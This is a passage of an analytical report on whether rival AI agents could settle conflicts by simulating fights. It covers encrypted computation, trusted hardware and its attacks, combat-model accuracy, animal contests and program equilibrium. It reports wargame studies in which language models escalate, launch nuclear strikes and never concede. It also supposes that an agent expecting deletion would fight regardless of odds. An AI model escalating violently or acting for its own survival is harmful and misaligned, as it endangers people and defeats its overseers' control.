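*FuseFSS* (2026) used two servers, each with a high-end graphics card, to run BERT-large, a language model from 2018 with roughly 340 million parameters. Processing 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 3.0 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic. The servers also needed 37 gigabytes of keys, prepared in advance and usable only for that passage.

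Larger models are still impractical for most purposes. According to a survey, *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to handle a model with 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes for each token it generated, and most tests still stop at models about the size of BERT. If a simulated fight required two such 7-billion-parameter models to write 1,000 tokens each, one fight would take about a week at that speed, and 100 fights run one after another would take nearly two years. The leading models are much larger and often write far more than 1,000 tokens before they act.

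Computing on encrypted data has become much faster. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program* (2014) that the original method for doing arbitrary calculations on encrypted data was a hundred trillion times slower than ordinary computing. The system in *ENSI* (2025) could run a 700-million-parameter language model on encrypted passages of 2,048 tokens. For now, though, two agents would do better to keep the secret part of the calculation small. They could measure their abilities in separate sealed tests, then use secure computation only to put the scores into an agreed formula. The formula would leave out much of what the agents might do in a real fight.

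Many of these figures also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages, which cryptographers call semi-honest behaviour. Rivals close to war might well send false messages. Hemenway and colleagues show how to add checks against this, and *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) describes a compromise in which cheats have some chance of being caught, such as one in ten. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not an agent that could win a war by cheating.

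RAND thinks encrypted computation suits parties who trust each other enough to believe each other's inputs but not enough to share their data. One possible use it lists is for allies to check that their war plans don't conflict, which is an easier case than enemies settling a war.

### Hardware that its owner can't read

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including software that the owner controls. It can run a program at close to normal speed, so it could handle simulations far too large for secure multiparty computation. The two sides would use remote attestation to check from a distance what the machine is running:

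1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. The processor loads the simulator and computes its hash. It signs the hash together with a new encryption key.
3. A and B check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the program they agreed on.
4. They encrypt their declarations with the new key, so that only the sealed program can read them.

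A valid attestation is evidence that a genuine processor loaded the agreed program. It doesn't show that the program models war correctly or that its inputs are true. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) lists further problems. An attacker may be able to infer secrets from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Unlike protected CPUs, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which can run large AI models, didn't keep data in their memory confidential, so operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on to clear the memory. Outsiders can fully check an attestation only if they can see all the code, which often includes proprietary software.

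In 2025, several academic teams published physical attacks on trusted hardware from leading chip makers. The attacks bypassed the hardware's memory protection and in some cases recovered signing keys, using fairly cheap equipment and access to the machine. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical tampering. That may be tolerable for a cloud customer, who can rely to some extent on the provider's guards and reputation, but in a settlement the person with access to the machine may be an adversary.

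If A owned the machine, it might be able to read B's declaration. With a stolen signing key, A could run its own program on an ordinary computer and send B a valid signature for the program they had agreed on. B would then hand over its secrets and receive a verdict that A had made up. Checking the signature more carefully wouldn't help, because the key is real.

Neither side should own the machine or have unsupervised access to it. RAND mentions an alternative that needs little cryptography: start with a clean machine, let both parties watch it throughout, and wipe it afterwards. Another option is to split the secrets between two protected machines, one owned by each side, so that an owner who broke into its own machine would find only random-looking shares. But this would bring back the slow exchange of messages that the hardware was meant to avoid.

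### A shared model as the arbiter

Cryptography and trusted hardware both need a program that says exactly what to compute. Some of what matters in a war, such as a written battle plan, is hard to put into a program. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could read such material and act as the trusted third party. The participants would agree on the model, its instructions, what they may submit and what it may output. The model would have to forget everything after each use, and the system around it would have to block any output that wasn't on the approved list.

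For a simulation settlement, A and B might each submit a description of their forces and plans to a model that can output only a whole percentage from 0 to 100. This resembles DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box, except that the box would hold one neutral model instead of a copy of each agent.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a model's guarantees are weaker than a mathematical proof. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on a task with a definite answer, which was to check whether any two linked points in a coloured graph shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, though it did better at writing code to do the check. Current models are far more capable, but it would still make sense for the model to turn the two submissions into inputs for an ordinary simulation program and let that program do the calculation.

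A side could also word its submission to manipulate the model, for instance by describing a weak force in terms that the model tends to overrate. Such wording is easier to find if the model is public, because a side can privately test thousands of versions beforehand. But attestation on trusted hardware works best with a public model, since the parties need to know what they are checking.

Shumailov and colleagues expect the shared model to run on trusted hardware for now. So the model can let the parties simulate more, but it doesn't protect them from whoever has access to the machine.

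### What the verdict gives away

Even perfect secrecy during the calculation doesn't hide what a side can work out from the result. The standard definition of privacy in secure computation allows this, because it only forbids learning more about another party's input than the output already implies. Suppose the result is A's chance of winning, calculated as p = sA/(sA + sB), where sA and sB are the two sides' strengths. If B knows that its own strength is 40 and the simulator reports 0.6, B can calculate that A's strength is 40 × 0.6/0.4 = 60.

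The simulator could reveal less by rounding the probability, or by using it to draw a winner at random and announcing only the winner. In the table, B initially thinks A's strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100.

| Verdict | What B learns about A's strength |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 0.6 | It is 60 |
| 0.6, rounded to the nearest tenth | It is between 49 and 74 |
| "A wins" | It could still be anything from 1 to 100, but B's average estimate rises from 50.5 to about 60.5 |

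The parties can accept more rounding when they would lose more by fighting. In the running example, fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.10 and B's by 0.15. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves the division by at most 0.05, so both sides still do better than by fighting. Rounding to the nearest quarter can move it by up to 0.125. If A's chance of winning were 0.62, A would get 0.50 and would rather fight for an expected 0.52. Rivals who would lose little by fighting therefore need a more precise verdict, which reveals more about the inputs.

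Rounding also fails if B can run the simulation more than once. If A's strength is 60, the rounded verdict is 0.6 when B declares a strength of 49 and 0.5 when B declares 50. B can work out from these two results that A's strength is 60 or 61. The parties should therefore commit to their inputs and allow only one run. Repeated disputes cause a similar leak, even if the simulator outputs only the winner, because B can count how often it wins.

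A verdict that names only the winner protects secrecy best, though there are other reasons to prefer a split or a lottery. If each side's share equals its probability of winning, a split reveals that probability, because each side can see how much it received.

In a realistic simulation, many facts would affect the odds, so B couldn't calculate any one of them from p. But as with Bob's exploit, a surprising verdict could prompt B to look for whatever A is hiding. A binding agreement protects A from the effects of that search only in the present dispute.

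### Quitting after seeing the result

At the end of a calculation with secret shares, each side holds one share of the verdict and has to send it to the other. If B sends its share first, A learns the verdict before B does. If A dislikes the verdict, it can withhold its own share and blame a broken connection. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if no party can get the result while keeping it from the others.

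Suppose the verdict gives A a share of 0.50. If A quits and fights, it can normally expect only 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. But if A has learned enough about B's strength to raise its own chance of winning to 0.65, it can expect 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 from fighting, so it will quit. A would stay if quitting meant losing a deposit worth more than 0.05 of the prize. With deposits, though, A might cut B's connection to make B look like the one who quit.

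A lottery makes quitting more tempting. If A has a 40% chance of winning each draw and can restart whenever it loses, it has a 78% chance of winning within three draws. A stopped draw should therefore count as a loss, or the parties should have to resume it with the same random numbers.

Sending the verdict in small pieces only partly prevents a party from gaining an advantage by quitting early. If the parties take turns revealing one binary digit of p at a time, A can never be more than one digit ahead. But the first digit shows whether p is above one half, which may be all A needs to know. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties without outside help can't toss a perfectly fair coin, because one of them can always bias the result somewhat by quitting at the right moment. Adding more rounds can reduce the bias but can't remove it.

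A third participant can solve the problem. *Cryptographically Secure Computation* (Shen, Varia and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to share a secret among three parties so that any two can recover it. The secret is the number at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point on the line. If the secret is 60 and the line rises by 7 at each step, the three parties receive 67, 74 and 81. Any two points determine the line and therefore the 60, but a single point fits every possible secret. If A quits, B and the third party can finish without it. However, the third party could also join with A to uncover B's secrets.

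Trusted hardware alone doesn't guarantee fairness, because whoever controls the machine's power and network cable can let one message out and block the other. It is safer to send the verdict straight to the program that holds the disputed resource and show it to the two sides only after the transfer. A could still refuse to cooperate, but it would have to decide before knowing whether it had won.

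## How well wargames and combat models predict real fights

A simulator can keep both sides' secrets and still be wrong about who would win. The evidence on how wrong it might be comes from models of human wars, which are of four main kinds. Attrition equations calculate how fast two forces destroy each other. Statistical models apply patterns from past battles to new ones. In a wargame, people play the commanders or leaders, and rules or umpires decide what follows from their choices. More recently, researchers have let AI models play those roles.

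Someone who knows how a battle ended can often adjust a model until it gives the same result. A convincing test therefore uses forecasts made in advance, or battles that the modeller didn't use to build the model. In such a test, the model should beat a simple rule such as always picking the larger side.

### Lanchester's laws

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised the best-known attrition equations during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result from two assumptions. Red has R units, and each destroys r green units in a given time. Green has G units, and each destroys g red units in the same time. The two forces therefore shrink at these rates:

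dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating this shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If that value is positive, only green's numbers can reach zero, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

Suppose 1,000 units meet 700 equally effective ones and fight until one side is gone. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000,000 − 490,000 = 510,000, so the larger side ends with √510,000, or about 714 units, having lost about 286. Its advantage in numbers counts twice, because it has more units shooting and more units to share the enemy's fire.

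The square law assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force is also easier to hit, and strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square. This is the linear law, which Lanchester also applied to hand-to-hand fighting. A third approach uses past battles to estimate the power to which numbers should be raised. MacKay reports an analysis of a range of battles that implies a power of about 0.7.

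| Power of numbers | Survivors when 1,000 meet 700 equals | Winner if red has twice the units and green's are three times as effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (square law) | 714 | Red |
| 1 (linear law) | 300 | Green |
| 0.7 (fitted to past battles) | 116 | Green |

Anyone simulating a fight would have to know beforehand which version applied. MacKay notes that the best-fitting values researchers have found vary enormously from battle to battle, and concludes that this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle. Tactics can also change the result without changing the law. In the last column, green would win even under the square law if it could split red into two halves and fight them one after the other, and it would finish with 58% of its force.

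Small errors in the inputs matter most when the sides are nearly equal. Suppose 1,000 red units meet 980 green ones and the simulator is set to treat them as equally effective. Under the square law, red wins with 199 units left. But if green's units are really 5% more effective, green wins with about 90 left. The simulator would predict the wrong winner in the battle of 1,000 against 700 only if its setting for relative effectiveness were off by a factor of more than two.

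The simulator could allow for this uncertainty by running the equations many times with different plausible values. If its estimate of green's relative effectiveness is typically off by 10%, red wins about 66% of the runs. But if the simulator should have centred those values 5% higher, the correct figure is about 47%. This 19-percentage-point difference is more than either side in the running example would lose by fighting.

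### Fitting old battles and predicting new ones

Lanchester's laws can fit a past battle very well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-evaluation of Iwo Jima, the 36-day battle between American and Japanese forces in 1945. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the square law scored 0.99, the linear law 0.90, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, 0.94. All three fit the same battle, yet they predict very different losses for the winner and sometimes different winners. The basic laws fit Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, poorly, even after researchers divided it into phases and weighted different types of force differently.

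MacKay expects the equations to fit poorly because they describe constant slaughter without tactics, and people are unlikely to keep accurate daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements.

More detailed models include factors such as weapons and terrain. One is the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, which the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy developed from historical data. In 1996 the Dupuy Institute, an American research organisation, tested it on 76 battles between units of roughly battalion size, from the First World War onwards. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (Lawrence, 1997) and earlier parts of the series report how well it predicted the winners.

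The researchers first ran the model on each battle, assuming that both sides fought equally well for their numbers and equipment. The model got 68% of the results right. Always picking the larger side would have been right 67% of the time, so the model did better by about one battle in 76.

Each run also produced an estimate of how much better one side must have fought to get the real result. When the researchers put this "combat effectiveness value" into a second run, the model got 84% right. But the value came from the battle's real result, so the second run wasn't a forecast.

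Lawrence argues in the model's defence that a forecaster would often have known which side was better trained. In seven of the eight modern battles that caused problems, giving that side a reasonable advantage, usually around 2, produced the right winner. But a forecaster would also need to know the size of the advantage. In four battles of the 1982 Falklands War, the model needed values of 2.4, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.7 for the British. The highest value is about 40% above the lowest, although the battles were fought between the same two countries within about three weeks.

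Whether the model beats the simple rule of picking the larger side also depends on the period. In the Second World War battles, the larger side won 87% of the time, while Lawrence estimates that the model can predict about 80% of such battles, even with some allowance for effectiveness. In the modern battles, the larger side won only 47% of the time, and he estimates the model's accuracy at over 90%. A detailed model may therefore be most useful when the relative size of the forces is a poor predictor of the winner, but its success in those battles also depended most on the effectiveness values.

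The model underestimated losses on both sides at Tu-Vu, where Viet Minh forces attacked a Moroccan unit of the French army. It predicted 140 casualties among the defenders and 208 among the attackers, but the defenders lost 250 of 420 people and the attackers 1,200 of 7,000. The attackers won, although the model still favoured the defenders after the effectiveness adjustment. Lawrence concludes that the model can't predict extreme losses when a side is willing to attack or defend regardless of casualties. This failure may be especially relevant to AI agents, because agents that can replace lost copies of themselves might be willing to accept losses that few human armies would.

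### Predicting whole wars

Political scientists usually measure the relative power of states in wars and smaller military disputes with the capability ratio, which compares resources such as troops, military spending and industry. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio predicts how disputes end barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and report that it predicts an order of magnitude better. When they replaced the ratio with this score in 18 earlier analyses, the fit usually improved, including on cases not used to fit the model.

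The new score's improvement over guessing may still be modest, even if it is ten times the ratio's. If the ratio made 2% less error than guessing, for example, the new score would make 20% less. But both measures use the same data, so much of the ratio's weakness must come from how it combines that data. Two agents that had verified each other's forces could still get a nearly useless prediction from a bad formula.

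To reach a settlement, the agents also need to forecast what each side would lose by fighting. *Predicting the costs of war* uses machine learning to predict battle deaths in fatal disputes and wars between 1816 and 2007. On cases outside its training data, the best model did 25% better than a baseline with no information about the countries involved, and 9% better than a simple linear model.

Two American forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War, between Iraq and a US-led coalition, greatly overestimated casualties. Anderson (2020) compares them in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. The Third Army, which planned for US ground forces, expected as many as 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days and a war lasting six months. Dupuy's group used historical data and publicly predicted 3,337 casualties and 42 days. The actual number of casualties was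 519.

Anderson argues that Dupuy's success shows the value of quantitative forecasting. Dupuy was much closer, but his casualty figure was still more than six times too high. He may have been almost exactly right about the length of the war, because Anderson's figure of 100 hours covers only the ground fighting. With the air attacks that came first, the whole campaign lasted about six weeks. One war is too little evidence to show which method is generally better. Two rivals that overestimated their losses this badly would wrongly judge many deals to be better than fighting.

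In early 2022 American officials made the opposite error, warning that Kyiv could fall within days of a Russian invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February, and by early April its forces had withdrawn from around the city. It was much easier to count Russia's advantage in equipment than to judge how well its army would supply itself and how hard Ukrainians would fight.

According to *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, some people doubt that anyone can forecast conflict accurately, because small, unexpected events can have enormous consequences. For example, in Syria in 2011, the authorities tortured a group of boys who had painted graffiti on school walls, and the protests that followed grew into a civil war. Researchers hope that more data and machine learning will improve forecasts.

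But this argument is mostly about whether fighting will start, as is much recent forecasting. For example, *Revenge of the Experts*, an analysis from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), puts the chance of conflict at about 70% in crises where one side sees its survival at stake, compared with 37% in less serious ones. A simulator's task is easier in one way, because it can assume the fight happens and need only predict how it ends. It still has to account for small events during the fight that change the result.

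### Human players and AI players

Few wargames produce a forecast that can be checked, because organisers mostly use them to explore how people might respond to a crisis or to find weaknesses in a plan. Organisers may therefore choose instructive events over likely ones.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 107 national security experts, divided into 21 teams, advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president then let the weapon fire automatically, and it killed or injured Chinese sailors by mistake. The researchers could therefore see how every team would respond to the accident, but not how likely such an accident was. A wargame meant to estimate odds would also need many more runs, because with 21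 games, an estimate of a probability near one half would typically be off by about 0.11.

AI players make extra runs much cheaper. Lamparth and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to simulate the teams, and ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. Both models were more likely than the humans to escalate in the first part of the game.

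The models also had trouble representing particular people. Their choices didn't change significantly when the researchers described all the players on a team as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths. But the models chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion between the players. A simulator with these flaws would predict much the same behavior from a cautious rival as from a reckless one, and its verdict could depend on whether it was set to write out a discussion first, which has nothing to do with the fight. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

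In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action had been changed.

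Claude and GPT-5.2 played six games against each other. Claude won all three that had no deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three that had one. If so few games are any guide, a forecast of even odds based on the overall 3–3 record would have been badly wrong in both conditions. A simulator would therefore need to reproduce the time pressure of the real dispute as well as the right agents.

The models could also mispredict each other's moves. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a game with a deadline in which Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it with a nuclear attack. No model in any game chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. A simulator that used these models to represent human leaders would probably make wars look longer and more destructive than they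 are.

Both experiments compare how players behave, without testing a forecast of an actual war. Payne argues that AI simulations could be a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning. If the models were the rivals in a real conflict, the games would be more direct evidence of how they might act, although a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently.

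### When the fighters are software

Fights between AI agents should be easier to simulate than wars in one important respect, because they can be rerun from the same starting conditions. Nobody can fight the Falklands War again, but two agents could repeatedly run copies of themselves in a copy of the network they were fighting over, changing one thing at a time to see what affected the result. They could also measure how effective each agent was against the other before the real fight, while Lawrence had to work this out from the results of battles. Small differences in a model's output between runs would matter little, because estimating the odds doesn't require identical runs.

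Running a simulation more times reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the simulated network lacks a backup server that the real one has, all 10,000 runs will contain the same mistake. The Dupuy Institute could check its model against 76 real battles. AI agents have no record of past wars with each other, so they couldn't check whether sides given a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time.

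Agents might build a record of a simulator's accuracy by simulating some minor disputes and then fighting them out. If the simulator gave one side a 70% chance in each of 100 disputes and was accurate, the favourites should win about 70, usually between 65 and 75. If they won only 55, the simulator would clearly be overconfident. But agents would have good reason to save their best exploits for more important disputes, so a simulator could predict the small fights well and still be wrong about a large one.

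## How animals settle contests by assessing each other

Animals have fought over food, mates and territory throughout their evolution, whereas AI agents have no record of fights with each other. In many species, the likely loser often leaves voluntarily before a full fight. These contests are the closest existing case of rivals acting on a forecast of a fight's outcome.

### When leaving is better than fighting

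Biologists call an animal's fighting ability its resource-holding potential. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) include in it features of the animal, such as size and weapons, and circumstances that favour it, such as a better posture in a struggle between insects. They treat what each side stands to gain separately.

In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker argued that animals should assess each other's fighting ability before they commit to a dangerous fight. Suppose winning is worth 1, leaving at once is worth nothing, and each animal loses 0.3 through injury and spent energy if they fight. An animal with a 0.2 chance of winning can expect 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 from fighting, so it should leave, while its rival can expect 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and should stay. But if neither can tell which is stronger, each puts its own chance at 0.5, expects 0.2, and fights. Natural selection should therefore favour animals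 that use displays and restrained fighting to compare strength, and leave when their chance of winning is below a critical value, here 0.3.

The critical value is lower for an animal with more at stake. If a territory is worth twice as much to its owner, perhaps because the owner has already built a nest there, the owner should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 0.15.

The weaker animal leaves without an enforcer only when the contest is so lopsided that it would do worse by fighting. With the original payoffs, two rivals whose chances are 0.4 and 0.6 would both rather fight than leave with nothing, even if they knew the odds exactly. B in the report's running example would also rather fight, since it can expect 0.15 from a fight. Agents that can divide the prize could settle many disputes that animals would have to fight out.

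### Learning from each exchange

Animals seldom know the odds when they meet. The sequential assessment model, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983, shows how they could learn them during the contest:

1. Two animals meet and know little about their relative strength.
2. They exchange displays, pushes or blows. Each exchange gives each animal a rough measurement of how much stronger or weaker it is than its rival.
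3. Each animal averages its measurements so far.
4. If an animal's average falls below a threshold, it leaves. Otherwise the contest continues with another exchange.

The threshold starts low because one bad exchange may be chance, and it rises as evidence builds up. If a single measurement is typically off by σ, the average of n independent measurements is typically off by σ/√n.

Suppose one animal is weaker by 1 unit and σ is 2 units. After one exchange, the weaker animal has a 31% chance of measuring itself as the stronger one. After 16 exchanges, the chance is about 2%. If the animal is weaker by only a quarter of a unit, it needs 256 exchanges to be equally sure. Evenly matched rivals therefore have longer contests, and may have to use more dangerous behaviour that gives better information. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*,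 Parker and Rubenstein (1981) likewise found that selection favours short contests when the difference in ability is large, each round is informative, and fighting does a lot of harm relative to the value of the prize.

An animal measures its actual rival, so it avoids the modelling mistakes that running a simulator more times can't remove. It can still misjudge the contest if what it measures, such as the loudness of a call, is a poor guide to who would win.

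### Animals that judge only themselves

An animal could also follow a simpler rule, called self-assessment, and ignore its rival's strength. Each animal then continues until it reaches its own limit, which might depend on how much energy it has. The weaker animal usually has the lower limit and leaves first. Under mutual assessment, which includes the sequential model, the loser leaves when it judges that it is weaker, possibly long before it reaches its limit. Only mutual assessment resembles a simulation settlement, because under self-assessment neither animal forecasts the result.

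These rules are hard to tell apart. Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed in *The mismeasure of animal contests* that contests can be shorter between rivals that differ more in size even when each animal assesses only itself. Biologists had found this pattern in many species and taken it as evidence of mutual assessment.

If animals of sizes 1 to 5 each give up after as many minutes as their size, the smaller animal in any pair loses, and its size sets the length of the contest. The only pair that differs by 4 is 1 against 5, and their contest lasts one minute. The pairs that differ by 1 have losers of size 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their contests last 2.5 minutes on average. Contests get shorter as the difference grows, although no animal knows anything about its rival. The reason is that a loser much smaller than its rival is usually small compared with other losers too.

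Taylor and Elwood solve this by relating contest length to the loser's strength and the winner's strength separately. In the example, an animal of size 2 holds out for two minutes whether its rival is size 3, 4 or 5, so the winner's size has no effect. If losers were assessing their rivals, they would give up sooner against larger ones.

This test does not distinguish mutual assessment from cumulative assessment, in which animals fight to their own limits but also hurt or tire each other, so a strong rival brings the loser to its limit sooner. Biologists try to tell the two apart by matching rivals for size and comparing large pairs with small ones.

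| Rule | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger | If both are stronger but evenly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | Longer contest | No effect | Longer contest |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | Longer contest |
| Mutual assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | No effect |

The new test changed how biologists saw some well-known displays. In Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (2019), Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood describe male orb-weaving spiders that stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs, as if to compare them. The winner's size had no effect on how long the contest lasted. Stalk-eyed flies line up their eye stalks, and an early study concluded that the flies were comparing them. A reanalysis found no effect of the winner's size, but a later study of the order of the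 flies' behaviour again supported mutual assessment.

### Roaring stags and sparring mantis shrimp

Red deer stags compete for groups of females in the autumn. They lock antlers and push, which can injure and sometimes kill them, but they spend much more time roaring at each other. Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979), in *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement*, studied whether roaring helps stags avoid fights. They followed deer on the Scottish island of Rum through four breeding seasons, recorded how often stags roared and fought, and played recorded roars to them through loudspeakers. They concluded that stags may use roaring to assess each other's fighting ability when they don't obviously differ in size.

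In a 2016 interview with Hari Sridhar, Clutton-Brock explained why a weak stag can't roar like a strong one. Roaring and pushing both depend on the condition of a stag's muscles. Stags don't feed during the breeding season, and as they tire, their roars become quieter and they can't keep roaring several times a minute, day and night.

This is good evidence that roaring carries information about strength, but weaker evidence that stags act on that information, because the study long predates Taylor and Elwood's test. Roaring also leaves many disputes unsettled. *The functions of antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) rejected the view that fights between stags are rare, and reported that males of the larger deer species are commonly injured.

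Green and Patek (2018), in *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, ran a more direct test on small crustaceans that compete for burrows and can strike with great force. They let one animal settle in an artificial burrow, then introduced an intruder and filmed the contest. They paired the animals at random in 35 contests and matched them to within 5% of body length in 29.

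In the random pairs, contests were shorter when the winner was heavier, which counts against pure self-assessment. In the matched pairs, average weight had no detectable effect on how long contests lasted. According to the table above, that favours mutual over cumulative assessment, but a sample of 29 contests could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. Some theorists also argue that both rules predict no effect in matched pairs.

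Green and Patek therefore also analysed the order of behaviour, comparing the observed sequences with 10,000 random reshuffles to find which steps followed each other more often than expected by chance. The animals typically moved from watching and approaching to displays or flicks of the antennae, then to sparring, and finally to retreat. They rarely went back from sparring to displays. This fits the sequential model, in which an animal has little reason to return to a behaviour once it has learned what it can from it. The model also predicts more sparring in matched pairs, where sparring made up 64.1% of behaviour, compared with 37.5% in random pairs.

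*The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)* (Green, 2018), an earlier analysis of 34 matched contests, found that 94% of strikes landed on the rival's armoured tailplate, which made the sparring less dangerous than it sounds. In a closely related species, the tailplates of heavier animals absorb more of a blow's energy, so the striker may learn from a blow how heavy its rival is. Winners struck about once more than losers on average, but no harder.

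The display that came before sparring was much less useful. Mantis shrimp spread their striking limbs to show them to a rival, but even the best limb measurement explained only 6% of the variation in strike force. In 17 of the 18 cases where an animal used the display, the contest still led to strikes. Earlier research had found that newly moulted mantis shrimp, whose bodies are too soft for fighting, use the display to bluff.

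Besides strength, ownership gave an animal an advantage. In the random pairs, an intruder needed to be heavier than the owner by about half the average body weight to have an even chance of winning. A simulation of these fights based only on the animals' weights would often predict the wrong winner.

### How common mutual assessment is

Mantis shrimp may be unusual. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined the results of many studies and found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment.

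Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, compared 22 species that use weapons in contests with 14 that don't. They expected the armed species to use mutual assessment, because fighting to the limit is more dangerous for them. Instead, contests in the armed species lasted longer when the loser was stronger, while the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which suggests self-assessment. Of the unarmed species, five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither pattern.

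These are averages over very different animals, and the mantis shrimp shows that an armed species can be an exception. A poor measure of strength could also hide an effect of the winner's strength. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that rivals will look for a forecast that takes little effort just because fighting is harmful.

Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons may evolve where losing is so bad that animals fight regardless of their opponent. In some fig wasps, males that lose rarely get to breed, and fights are often to the death. In *The evolution of fatal fighting*, Enquist and Leimar (1990) similarly found that fatal fighting depends partly on how valuable the prize is compared with the animal's future. An AI agent that expects its owner to delete it if it loses could behave the same way. A forecast of defeat would give it little reason to back down unless the settlement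 also let it survive.

*Further mismeasures of animal contests* (Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa, 2019) points out that a species need not follow one rule all the time. Mangrove killifish appear to assess each other during displays, but those that then fight seem to learn nothing more about their rival. When hermit crabs fight over a shell, the defender responds to how the attacker fights, while the attacker seems to learn little about the defender. Pigs need experience of contests before they can assess each other well. Piglets that had mixed with another litter before weaning later had shorter contests with strangers.

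### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Roars are hard to fake because they depend on the same muscles as fighting. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, distinguish signals like these, which an animal can't fake, from signals that a weak animal could fake only by losing more than it gained. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that signals need only be honest on average, and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

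An AI agent could give a similar signal of its computing power by solving hard problems within a time limit, since an agent with too few chips would be too slow. But this would reveal nothing about a secret exploit like Bob's. The closest equivalent of sparring would be to let each agent attack a part of the other's systems built to withstand attacks. A mantis shrimp can strike a tailplate many times and its next strike will be just as effective, but an agent that used its exploit in sparring might not be able to use it again.

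Animals also have rules for when to leave a fight, and natural selection has tested those rules over many generations of real fights. A stag doesn't need to calculate its odds, because stags that left too early or too late had fewer offspring. Two newly built agents would have to choose their thresholds for giving way without that history, and a bad choice could make them fight when they should settle or give way when they should hold out.

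Finally, an animal that leaves a contest keeps most of its options. A stag that backs down can look for other females, or return when the winner is tired. It accepts the result only while it expects to lose, so neither side needs to trust the other's promises. But a simulation settlement may require the loser to hand over something permanently, including resources it could have used to fight again.

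## Simulating an opponent who reacts to being simulated

A mantis shrimp learns about its rival by hitting it. Agent A could instead run the program of its rival, B, but B may want to run A's program for the same reason. A's plan for the fight then depends on a simulation of B, whose plan depends on a simulation of A, and because this repeats without end, none of the simulations finishes.

Researchers usually study this regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Fearon's gunslingers are in much the same position.

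When players submit programs that can run each other, an obvious approach is to write one that simulates the other program and does whatever it does, so that a rival gains nothing by defecting. Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, explains that this works if one side submits its program first and the other side then responds. If both submit such a program at the same time, the programs simulate each other forever.

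### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program now known as the ε-grounded FairBot. It has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
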